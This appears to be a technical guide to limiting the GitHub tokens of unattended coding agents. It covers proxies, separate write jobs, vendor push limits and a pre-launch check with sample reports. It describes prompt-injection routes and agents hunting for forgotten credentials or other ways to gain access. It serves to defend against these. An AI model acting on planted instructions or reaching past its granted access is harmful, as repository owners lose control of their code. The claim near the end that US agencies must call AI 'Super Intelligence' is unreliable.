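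A required review also depends on who counts as the author. GitHub doesn't let the person who asked its Copilot agent for a pull request approve that pull request. Otherwise one person could get a change into main by asking the agent to write it and then approving the result. The person who sets up a scheduled Copilot task can't approve its work either. A team that runs an agent through its own app may not have this protection, so the person who wrote the agent's instructions could approve whatever it produces. For important changes, the team can require a second approval.

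Some rules block agents entirely. Many organisations require signed commits, which carry cryptographic proof of who made them. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), Copilot's agent couldn't sign its commits until April 2026, so it couldn't work in repositories with that rule. A team might have switched the rule off to let the agent in, which would have weakened the repository's security for everyone.

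Branch rules don't cover comments, so an agent could trigger a deployment by posting one, without changing any protected branch. Claude Code's auto-fix feature responds to failed tests and reviewers' comments, and it may post replies from the user's account. Anthropic warns that these replies can start other automation, such as Atlantis, a tool that can change a company's servers when somebody comments on a pull request.

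Branch rules are most valuable when nothing else limits where the agent can push. Claude Code, for example, can run on a developer's machine in "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether actions may proceed. Anthropic says this mode allows pushes to any branch of the repository in use, including the default branch. A branch rule may then be the only thing that keeps the agent's work out of that branch.

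### A program between the agent and GitHub

A wrapper is a program that holds the token and offers the agent a few fixed operations. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, describes one such tool, `github_publish`, which lets an agent without GitHub credentials request publication of its work. After accepting the agent's files, a separate program called the gateway commits the changes, pushes them to the session's branch and opens a draft pull request. The gateway works out the repository and branches from its own record of the session, so an instruction planted in the code shouldn't be able to send the work to another repository through this tool.

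Another option is a proxy that receives the agent's ordinary requests and forwards only those a policy allows. In NVIDIA's demonstration of OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, the policy allows `GET` requests to GitHub's API and blocks `PUT`, `POST` and `DELETE`. When Claude Code tried to write a file through the API, the proxy blocked and logged the request. It would also have blocked a `git push` over HTTPS.

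A policy that blocks `POST` requests is easy to write but imprecise. GitHub's GraphQL API uses `POST` even for read requests, so the policy would block those too. The linter agent also has to open pull requests, so somebody would need to write an exception for that operation on that repository.

Claude Code's cloud sessions run on virtual machines on Anthropic's servers and connect to GitHub through a proxy. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, Git on the virtual machine has only a substitute credential, which the proxy checks and replaces with the user's real GitHub token after the request leaves the machine. A `git push` works only on the session's current branch, and API requests reach only the repositories attached to the session.

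The proxy limits the agent in a way that GitHub's own tokens can't. But the documented branch limit applies to `git push`, and a program can also use GitHub's API to move or delete a branch, or to write a single file to it, as Claude Code tried to do in NVIDIA's example. Anyone building a proxy has to block these requests too, and anyone relying on a vendor's proxy should use a disposable repository to test whether it blocks them.

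Hiding a token also doesn't stop the agent from using it. If the proxy attaches the token to every permitted request, a malicious program on the same machine can send those requests too. The proxy therefore prevents theft of the token, but it prevents misuse only through its list of permitted operations. GitHub's *Security Architecture* similarly warns that the proxy through which Agentic Workflows reaches the AI model is not a barrier against code already running in the agent's container.

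### A read-only agent and a separate write job

In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, nothing separates the agent from the rest of the job, so a misled agent could read the job's secrets or send data to any address, as GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains. GitHub's Agentic Workflows therefore splits the run into several jobs. The agent's job can only read, and a later job makes the changes the agent asked for, which GitHub calls "safe outputs".

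If the linter agent's owner moved it to Agentic Workflows, the settings might look like this:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    allowed-files:
      - src/**
```

One pull request would then go through these steps:

1. The owner compiles the settings into a GitHub Actions workflow. If the agent's permissions included `contents: write`, compilation would fail.
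2. The agent fixes the warnings and commits the fixes in its own copy of the repository. It then calls a tool to request a pull request. The tool records the request, and nothing changes on GitHub.
3. The workflow exports the agent's commits as a patch, a file that lists every changed line.
4. A second job, which has no write access, gives the patch, the request and the original instructions to another AI agent. This agent looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, and answers true or false for each. A single "true" stops the workflow.
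5. A third job, with write access to contents and pull requests, takes the latest version of main and applies the patch to a new branch.
6. The third job pushes the branch and opens a draft pull request.

If a colleague changed the same lines on main during the night, the third job may be unable to combine the two versions. It then applies the patch to the commit the agent started from, and GitHub shows the conflict in the pull request for a person to resolve.

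The workflow also enforces limits on what the agent can submit. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* and GitHub's *Threat Detection* give these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per run | 1 |
| Files in one patch | 100 |
| Size of one patch | 1,024 KB |
| Status of the pull request | Draft, and the agent can't change this |
| Changes to protected files | The workflow refuses the patch |
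| AI check for threats | On; if the check itself fails, the run stops |
| Automatic tests on the pull request | Don't start |

Protected files include lists of a project's dependencies, such as `package.json`, instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md, the README, and everything in `.github`, which contains the workflow files. An attacker who misled the linter agent could use a change to one of these files to affect every later build or run.

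The line `src/**` in the settings limits the agent to one folder, which no GitHub token can do. If the agent fixed 30 warnings in `src` and one in `tests`, the workflow would refuse the whole patch and open no pull request. The owner can avoid this by listing `tests/**` under `excluded-files`, which removes those files from the patch and keeps the rest. For protected files, another setting makes the workflow open an issue for a person to review the change.

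This design has two other drawbacks. Automatic tests don't start on the pull request unless the team provides another token, which the write job uses to push an empty commit that triggers them. The agent never sees that token, but the team still has to manage it. The agent also finishes before the write job starts, so it can run tests on its own copy but can't push a change, read the results from GitHub's test machines and try again in the same run.

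### Where the separate write job can fail

Splitting the run into stages doesn't correct a bad configuration, as the GitLost leak showed. GitHub acknowledges in its description of the architecture that the split doesn't help if the permissions are wrong.

The AI check is a weak barrier on its own. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, and an attacker may have influenced the patch and description it reads, so a trick that misled the agent might also mislead the check. The team can add ordinary scanners, such as TruffleHog for secrets, whose results don't depend on a language model's judgement. The team can also switch the AI check off, so a pre-launch check should test whether it is still on.

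The ban on write permissions has exceptions. GitHub's *Permissions* says that it applies to the workflow's main permissions but not to custom jobs that a team adds. The agent's job is also allowed to have `id-token: write`, which lets it request a token for signing in to a cloud provider such as AWS. The linter agent doesn't need this permission, which GitHub calls safe because it can't change the repository. But if the provider trusts the workflow, the agent might use the permission to gain access to the team's servers.

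Some safe outputs have larger effects than opening a draft pull request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists one that merges pull requests and another that approves waiting workflow runs. If a team enabled the merge output for the linter agent and no branch rule required a review, the agent's code could reach main before anyone read it. GitHub marks the merge output as experimental and makes it wait for certain policy checks.

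In July 2026, GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* was still a working draft that warned of incompatible changes in later versions, so a team should repeat its tests after every upgrade.

A team can also build a simple version in ordinary GitHub Actions. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* includes an example in which one job runs Codex on a pull request and a second job, with write access to issues and pull requests, posts the answer as a comment. The second job checks only that the answer isn't empty, so it would publish a secret if somebody tricked Codex into including one. The team has to add its own checks between the two jobs.

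### How hosted coding agents limit pushes

A team that uses a vendor's hosted agent gets some of these limits without building anything. GitHub's and Anthropic's are the most clearly documented:

| | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Branches it can push to | The existing pull request's branch, or one new `copilot/` branch | The session's current branch |
| Repositories | Only the one it is working in | Those attached to the session |
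| Credential | The agent can't run `git push` itself | The GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine |
| Unattended runs | Ignore events from people without write access, by default | Push only to `claude/` branches, by default |

Copilot's limits are the stricter of the two. It can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review. GitHub Actions workflows don't run on its code until somebody with write access approves them, although a team can turn off this requirement. GitHub also hides from the agent any comments by people without write access, which removes the easiest route for prompt injection. The agent can't access other repositories, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*.

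Claude Code's unattended runs, called routines, can by default push only to branches whose names start with `claude/`. The setting "Allow unrestricted branch pushes" removes this limit for a chosen repository. But a new routine also includes every outside service the user has connected, and Claude can use all of their tools, including those that write, without asking. Somebody who set up the linter agent as a routine would have to remove those services by hand.

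How a user connects GitHub also affects what a session can access. With the command `/web-setup`, Claude Code sends Anthropic the token from GitHub's command-line program on the user's machine. Anthropic says any session the user starts can access every repository that token can. The proxy narrows this to the repositories attached to the session, but the stored token is still the outer limit, and for many developers it covers everything they work on. If an organisation runs the sessions on its own servers, Anthropic's proxy doesn't supply the Git credentials, and the organisation has to protect them itself.

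OpenAI's Codex limits what the agent can reach while it works. *Cloud environments* says that the scripts that prepare the container can use secrets, but Codex removes them before the agent starts. The agent then works offline unless the user allows internet access, according to *Agent approvals & security*. This is a good defence against leaks, since the agent has little to leak and no easy way to send it out. It is less clear which branches Codex can push to, so a team should rely on its own branch rules.

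Mistral's agent clones, commits and pushes with a token tied to the user's account. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* says that the agent gets the narrower of the user's permissions and the app's. A user with a limited role therefore limits the agent, while an administrator who starts the same task gives it all the access the app's permissions allow.

### Should an agent hold a token at all?

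GitHub argues in its specification for safe outputs that agents shouldn't have write tokens, because attackers want them and because changes an agent makes by calling the API directly are hard to trace to a task afterwards. GitHub also rejects forbidding all writes, which would limit agents to giving advice, and having a person approve each write, which would defeat the purpose of automation. GitHub makes the product that this argument favors, and it offers no measurements. But the Codex flaw supports the argument, because the attacker needed only a token in the container and no help from the model.

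The main reasons to give the agent a well-scoped token are practical. The team has one credential to set up and no wrapper to maintain, and the agent can push, read the test results and push again all night. A separate write job supports only the operations that somebody has configured. It also holds a write token, and it will open a pull request whether the code is good or subtly wrong. For a private repository in which only colleagues write issues, the remaining danger may be a deleted branch that somebody can restore from their own machine.

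Neither arrangement stops an agent that can publish text from leaking the code it reads.

The choice depends mostly on whether the team can list the agent's writes in advance and whether strangers can write text that the agent will read. The linter agent makes only one kind of write, a draft pull request, so a separate write job is the better choice. It would take its owner little effort and would remove the agent's power to delete branches, publish releases and approve colleagues' work. An agent that has to push repeatedly and react to test results needs more freedom, and a proxy that confines it to one branch is a reasonable compromise. Direct use of a token is hardest to justify for an agent that reads public issues. If a team allows it for other agents, the token should last for only one run, and branch rules should protect every branch except the agent's own.

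## What should the full check before launch contain, and when should it stop the run?

If a team does give the agent a token, it can combine the earlier tests into one program that runs just before the agent and decides whether to start it. Some tools already do a small version of this, such as semantic-release, which checks its access to a repository before publishing. The programming tutorial site Baeldung builds a start-up check for a coding agent. The check confirms that the working copy is on the right branch with no unfinished changes and that the machine has the build tool, so a run that would have failed after 40 minutes fails in ten seconds instead.

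Baeldung's program doesn't examine the agent's token, so a team would have to add those steps.

### The procedure

Each step below produces one of four results: PASS, WARN, BLOCK or UNKNOWN. Sorting the results is left to step 11.

```
check(run):
  1  CREDENTIAL   take the exact token the agent will receive
                  GitHub doesn't accept it          -> BLOCK, stop here
                  not registered for this task      -> BLOCK
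  2  EXPIRY       expires before start + time limit + 1 hour -> BLOCK
                  no expiry date                    -> WARN
  3  NEEDED SET   N = approved list for this task
                  no approved list                  -> BLOCK
  4  PERMISSIONS  G = what the platform lists
                  only the owner's own record       -> WARN
                  neither                           -> UNKNOWN
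  5  PROBES       for each write the task needs:
                  refused                           -> BLOCK
                  unclear reply                     -> UNKNOWN
  6  NEGATIVE     for each write GitHub should refuse:
                  allowed                           -> BLOCK
                  companion action failed           -> UNKNOWN
  7  COMPARE      anything in N but not in G        -> BLOCK
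                  anything in G but not in N        -> BLOCK or WARN
  8  SEARCH       any credential not on the list    -> BLOCK
  9  RULES        differ from the approved copy     -> BLOCK
 10  REVOKE       no named person, or no recent test -> BLOCK
 11  DECIDE       repeat each UNKNOWN step once
                  set aside BLOCKs with a valid exception
                  any BLOCK left                    -> STOP
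                  any UNKNOWN left, run unattended  -> STOP
                  otherwise                         -> START
                  save the report either way
```

The ten-step check should run to the end and report every result, unless GitHub rejects the token at step 1, which makes the later results meaningless. Baeldung's program stops at the first failure. That suits its three quick conditions, but with ten steps the owner would have to fix one problem and rerun the check to find the next.

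For step 2, the team needs a firm limit on how long the agent can run, because nobody can predict how long it will work. If the linter agent starts at 10 p.m. with an eight-hour limit, its token must stay valid until 7 a.m., including the spare hour. An installation token lasts an hour, so it would always fail this test. For that type, the program should confirm that whatever launches the agent can renew the token.

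The set of needed permissions in step 3 can sometimes come from the agent's settings. In Agentic Workflows, GitHub calculates an app token's permissions from the outputs a team has declared. GitHub's `gh aw secrets bootstrap` command checks a repository for the recommended token secrets by name and prints suggested scopes, so a secret with the right name but the wrong permissions would pass.

Steps 5 and 6 use the small probes that can run every night. The tests on a disposable copy run only after a change, so the program looks up their last result and confirms that the token, the owner's role and the rules have not changed since.

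Step 8 needs a list of expected credentials. The linter agent's list contains its GitHub token and the key to the model provider's service, which the agent's commands shouldn't be able to read. Any other credential blocks the run, even if the program can't tell what access it gives.

Step 10 requires that someone can cut off the agent's access and that the team has tried doing so. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends practising this the way a team tests software features. The team can create a spare token, revoke it and confirm that GitHub then rejects it with a 401. With a GitHub App, the launching program can request a new installation token after one is revoked, so the person must also be able to suspend the app.

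The person may be asleep when the run needs to be stopped. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists revocation at machine speed as a common request in companies' filings on agents to NIST, the US standards agency. The launching program can provide a simple form of this by revoking the token if the agent exceeds its time limit.

The team should also test the check itself. Baeldung deliberately gives its program bad input, such as a working copy with an unfinished change. The team can run a similar test without creating a dangerous token by temporarily changing the needed set. If it removes `pull_requests=write`, the check should report that permission as excess, and if it adds `issues=write`, the check should report that one as missing.

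### Which results should stop the run

| Finding | Unattended run | Supervised run |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | Block | Warn, since the user can supply it |
| Token expires too soon | Block | Warn |
| Excess that could do serious harm | Block | Block, unless the user accepts it for this session |
| Other excess | Warn | Warn |
| GitHub allows a write it should refuse | Block | Block |
| Unexpected credential within reach | Block | Warn |
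| Branch rules have changed | Block | Warn |
| Nobody can revoke the token | Block | Warn |
| Uncertain result | Repeat, then block | Warn |

A failed negative test blocks both kinds of run because the team was wrong about what the token can do. If GitHub lets the agent write to a repository the team thought it couldn't access, other assumptions about the token may be wrong too.

The strictest entry is probably the last. Most uncertain results have dull causes, such as a timeout, and stopping the run costs a night's work. To see why it's still worth stopping, suppose the night's work is worth V, the uncertain result hides a real problem with probability p, and that problem would cost H. Starting the agent makes sense only if

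V > p × H

If a night of linter fixes is worth $50 and repairing the damage from a misdirected agent costs $5,000 (both invented figures), the team should stop the run when p is above 1%. If a person is watching and would catch the problem four times out of five, the expected damage falls to a fifth and the threshold rises to 5%. The person can also look into the uncertain result immediately, so stopping to ask delays the work by a few minutes instead of a night.

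The argument is weaker if the check only tests whether the agent has enough access. A run that fails for lack of a permission wastes compute but usually does no harm. A team could reasonably let such runs start, especially if the agent pushes its branch in the first minute. However, an agent that is denied access may look for another way to get it.

Baeldung applies a similar rule to the agent's actions during the run. Its policy allows actions that are reversible and stay within the project, and leaves irreversible or publicly visible ones to a person. If the policy can't classify an action, the run stops. Without such a rule, an unattended agent could only wait for approval that nobody is there to give, or proceed without it.

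### False alarms and exceptions

A check with many steps will sometimes stop a good run. If each of ten steps fails by accident on 1% of nights, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or about three nights a month. Few owners would put up with that for long. Repeating a failed step ten minutes later helps a great deal: if the second attempt is also independent, the figure falls to about one night in a thousand. Real outages often last longer than ten minutes, so the true figure will be higher, but a single repeat is still the cheapest improvement a team can make.

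Repeating a step doesn't help if the program is consistently wrong, for instance when a long random string in the project's test data looks like a key. The owner then needs an exception. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes how people who get too many approval prompts learn to click "allow" by reflex. An owner who has to approve an exception every week will probably stop reading the requests too.

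Each exception should therefore cover one finding, for one token and one task. If the exception for the test data names the file and the string, a real key in the same file will still block the run. Someone other than the token's owner should approve the exception, since the owner wants the run to start. Each exception should also have an expiry date, and the team should have to give the reason again to renew it. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice, and the same is true of exceptions.

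Some findings shouldn't have exceptions. An exception for a missing permission is pointless because GitHub will reject the request anyway. An exception for untested revocation could leave the team unable to stop the agent during the run.

The agent mustn't be able to write to the files that contain the exceptions and the needed set. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make tonight's agent approve a broader token for tomorrow's. Keeping these files in a separate repository is safest, though the target repository's main branch will do if changes to it require a review.

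### Who should run the check

The agent should not check its own token, even though it can run commands and read the replies. Models can overestimate or underestimate the permissions a task needs, and an agent that has read a planted instruction may report whatever the attacker wants. Microsoft also warns against relying on prompts where a team needs a hard limit on access.

Baeldung's design only partly separates the check from the agents. The check is an ordinary program, but the agent that directs the others is instructed to run it first. If that agent skipped the instruction, the work would start without a check. A scheduled script is safer because it runs the check itself and starts the agent only if the check returns 0, the usual code for success. A check that crashes won't return 0, so the agent won't start.

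The check has to run in two places. The credential search needs the agent's own account and environment to find what the agent would find. The probes also need the agent's token. But listing an organisation's fine-grained tokens requires a GitHub App's credential, which the agent must never have. A sensible arrangement for the linter agent is:

1. The launching script starts a fresh container for the agent, without starting the model.
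2. A small program in the container runs the probes, searches for credentials and sends back the results.
3. A second program, on another machine or under another account, reads the token's permissions and the branch rules with its own credential.
4. That second program combines the results and decides.
5. If the result is START, the script starts the model in the same container.

The container should be new each night because an earlier run could have left something behind, such as a fake `git` program that always reports success. Only the results should pass from the second program to the script. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

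In GitHub Actions, the two parts can be separate jobs. Microsoft's training unit *Control agent capabilities using least privilege* recommends restricting secrets with GitHub environments. A secret stored in an environment is available only to jobs assigned to that environment. The team can put the app's key in an environment that only the checking job uses.

### When a passed check goes out of date

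A passed check describes the token only at the moment of the check. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes a recognised kind of security problem called time-of-check/time-of-use, in which something changes after one program checks it and before another relies on the result. For a repository credential, at least six things can change.

| Change | How the program can notice |
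|---|---|
| Somebody adds a scope or permission | Compare the permissions with those in the last report |
| The owner gets a higher role | Compare the owner's role in each repository the token covers |
| Somebody replaces the token | Compare a hash of the token with the saved one |
| The organisation creates a repository and the token covers all of them | Compare the list of repositories |
| An administrator edits a branch rule or exempts somebody | Compare the rules and the list of exemptions |
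| Somebody changes the agent's task | Compare the instructions with the version that somebody approved |

The last is easy to overlook because the token hasn't changed. If the owner tells the linter agent to update the project's libraries as well, the old needed set no longer describes the task. In a typical example from Microsoft, a team gives an agent read access to find problems, later asks it to fix them, and grants broader access than it intended. Microsoft recommends a new approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

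A check before every launch catches changes made during the day, but to catch changes made at night, the check has to run again while the agent works. If a change is equally likely at any time during an eight-hour run, a single check at the start leaves it unnoticed for four hours on average. Hourly checks reduce that average to half an hour.

The hourly check only has to read the permissions, repositories, roles and rules and compare them with the report from the start of the run. It can skip the write probes. Installation tokens make this convenient because the launching script has to request a new one every hour anyway, and GitHub's reply lists the new token's permissions. An extra check just before the agent's first push is also worthwhile, because a mistake there is harder to undo than anything the agent does in its own copy.

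If the hourly check finds a new reason to block, the script should save the agent's changes as a patch so that the night's work isn't lost, then stop the agent and revoke the token. If the result is uncertain, the script can freeze the container and retry the check for a few minutes, since GitHub may just be slow to reply.

### The linter agent with each token

Suppose the owner first registers the classic token with the `repo` scope. The agent runs in a fresh container, the rules on main are in order and the team tested revocation 12 days ago. At 10 p.m. the check produces this report:

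```
TASK     linter, unattended, limit 8 hours
TOKEN    classic, scope repo, acts as its owner
PASS     GitHub accepts the token; registered for this task
WARN     no expiry date
PASS     missing authority: none
PASS     write probes: contents, pull requests
PASS     GitHub refused a new workflow file
BLOCK    GitHub accepted a write to no-entry
BLOCK    can write to 42 repositories, task needs 1
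BLOCK    owner administers 6 of these repositories
WARN     commit and deployment statuses: not needed
UNKNOWN  owner's role in the organisation
PASS     no unexpected credentials
PASS     branch rules match the approved copy
PASS     revocation tested 12 days ago
RESULT   STOP
FIX      use a fine-grained token for the target repository
```

The token can write to 42 repositories, which are the owner's usual 40 plus `no-entry` and the disposable copy. The token passes every test of whether the agent can do its job, so a check for missing permissions alone would have started the run. All three BLOCK lines have the same cause, and one change fixes them.

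The owner then creates the fine-grained token. Because it is new, the team first runs the tests on the disposable copy, then removes the copy from the token. The next check produces this:

```
TASK     linter, unattended, limit 8 hours
TOKEN    fine-grained, acts as its owner
PASS     GitHub accepts the token; registered for this task
PASS     expires in 60 days
PASS     missing authority: none
PASS     write probes: contents, pull requests
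PASS     GitHub refused a new workflow file
PASS     GitHub refused a write to no-entry
PASS     covers 1 repository, task needs 1
PASS     excess permissions: none
PASS     no unexpected credentials
PASS     branch rules match the approved copy
PASS     revocation tested 12 days ago
RESULT   START
```

The 60 days fit GitHub's advice to limit personal tokens in Agentic Workflows to 90 days or less. The check should start warning roughly two weeks before the token expires, so that the owner can replace it before a run fails.

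"Excess permissions: none" means that GitHub offers no narrower permissions for this task. The agent can still do things the task doesn't require, such as deleting a colleague's branch, and the team accepted this when it approved the permissions the task needs.

If the owner ran the agent on a laptop instead of in a fresh container, the same token would probably fail at step 8 because of the owner's SSH key.

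### How published guidance compares

Microsoft and NIST have both published advice on agents' identities and access, and it covers some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | Microsoft's July post | Microsoft's training unit | NIST's blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and owner | A separate identity with a named owner | Not covered | A separate identity tied to a user or system |
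| Expiry | Temporary access should expire | Not covered | Short-lived credentials |
| Needed set | Roles built around single tasks | Minimum permissions for each job, with the reason for any write access | Tightly scoped access |
| Write probes and negative tests | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Missing authority | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Excess authority | Regular reviews, including of combined permissions | Read-only by default | Warns against broad access |
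| Other credentials | Warns against shared secrets | Restricts secrets to certain jobs | Warns that agents may find forgotten ones |
| Branch rules | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revocation | Practised in advance | Not covered | Not covered |
| Uncertain results | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The advice mostly covers how to grant access, not how to confirm that a grant works as intended, which is the purpose of the probes and negative tests. Microsoft's post recommends "onboarding checks" for a new agent but doesn't define them. This is understandable, since the post covers email, files and cloud services as well as code, and a useful probe depends on the platform. The advice probably leaves out missing authority because security advice is mainly about preventing harm, and an agent with too little access wastes the night but harms nobody.

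Microsoft also recommends practising recovery, so that a team knows how to undo an agent's unwanted changes as well as how to cut off its access, and keeping a log that connects each action to the agent's identity, its role and the person it acted for. The procedure above includes neither. The linter agent's fine-grained token doesn't meet the logging recommendation, because GitHub shows the agent's pull requests under the token owner's name. The agent should have a GitHub App or a machine user instead, by Microsoft's and NIST's standard.

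In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, released a list of the ten main risks of AI agents, which it says more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to (OWASP, 2025). Descope, which sells identity software, quotes several of the list's remedies, including "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task" and human approval for any action that changes the agent's goal. An installation token for each run would meet the first requirement, but the linter agent's 60-day token would not. Nobody is present to give approval during an unattended run, so the nearest equivalent to the second is to stop the run. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights the principle of "least agency", which limits how much an agent may do by itself as well as what it can access. On that principle, a team should ask whether a task needs an unattended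 agent before choosing a token.

NIST has no finished rules for agents' credentials yet. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, put questions to the public instead. One was how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and another was whether its permissions could change as its situation does. They listed software development as a possible use to study. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a talk by Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies have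 had to use for AI since an executive order of September 2026.)

A second NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, would adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. It proposes separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In October 2026, the only outline on its page was for predictive AI, which makes forecasts and doesn't act on repositories. Until the single-agent version appears, a team that wants a standard for its check has to write its own.
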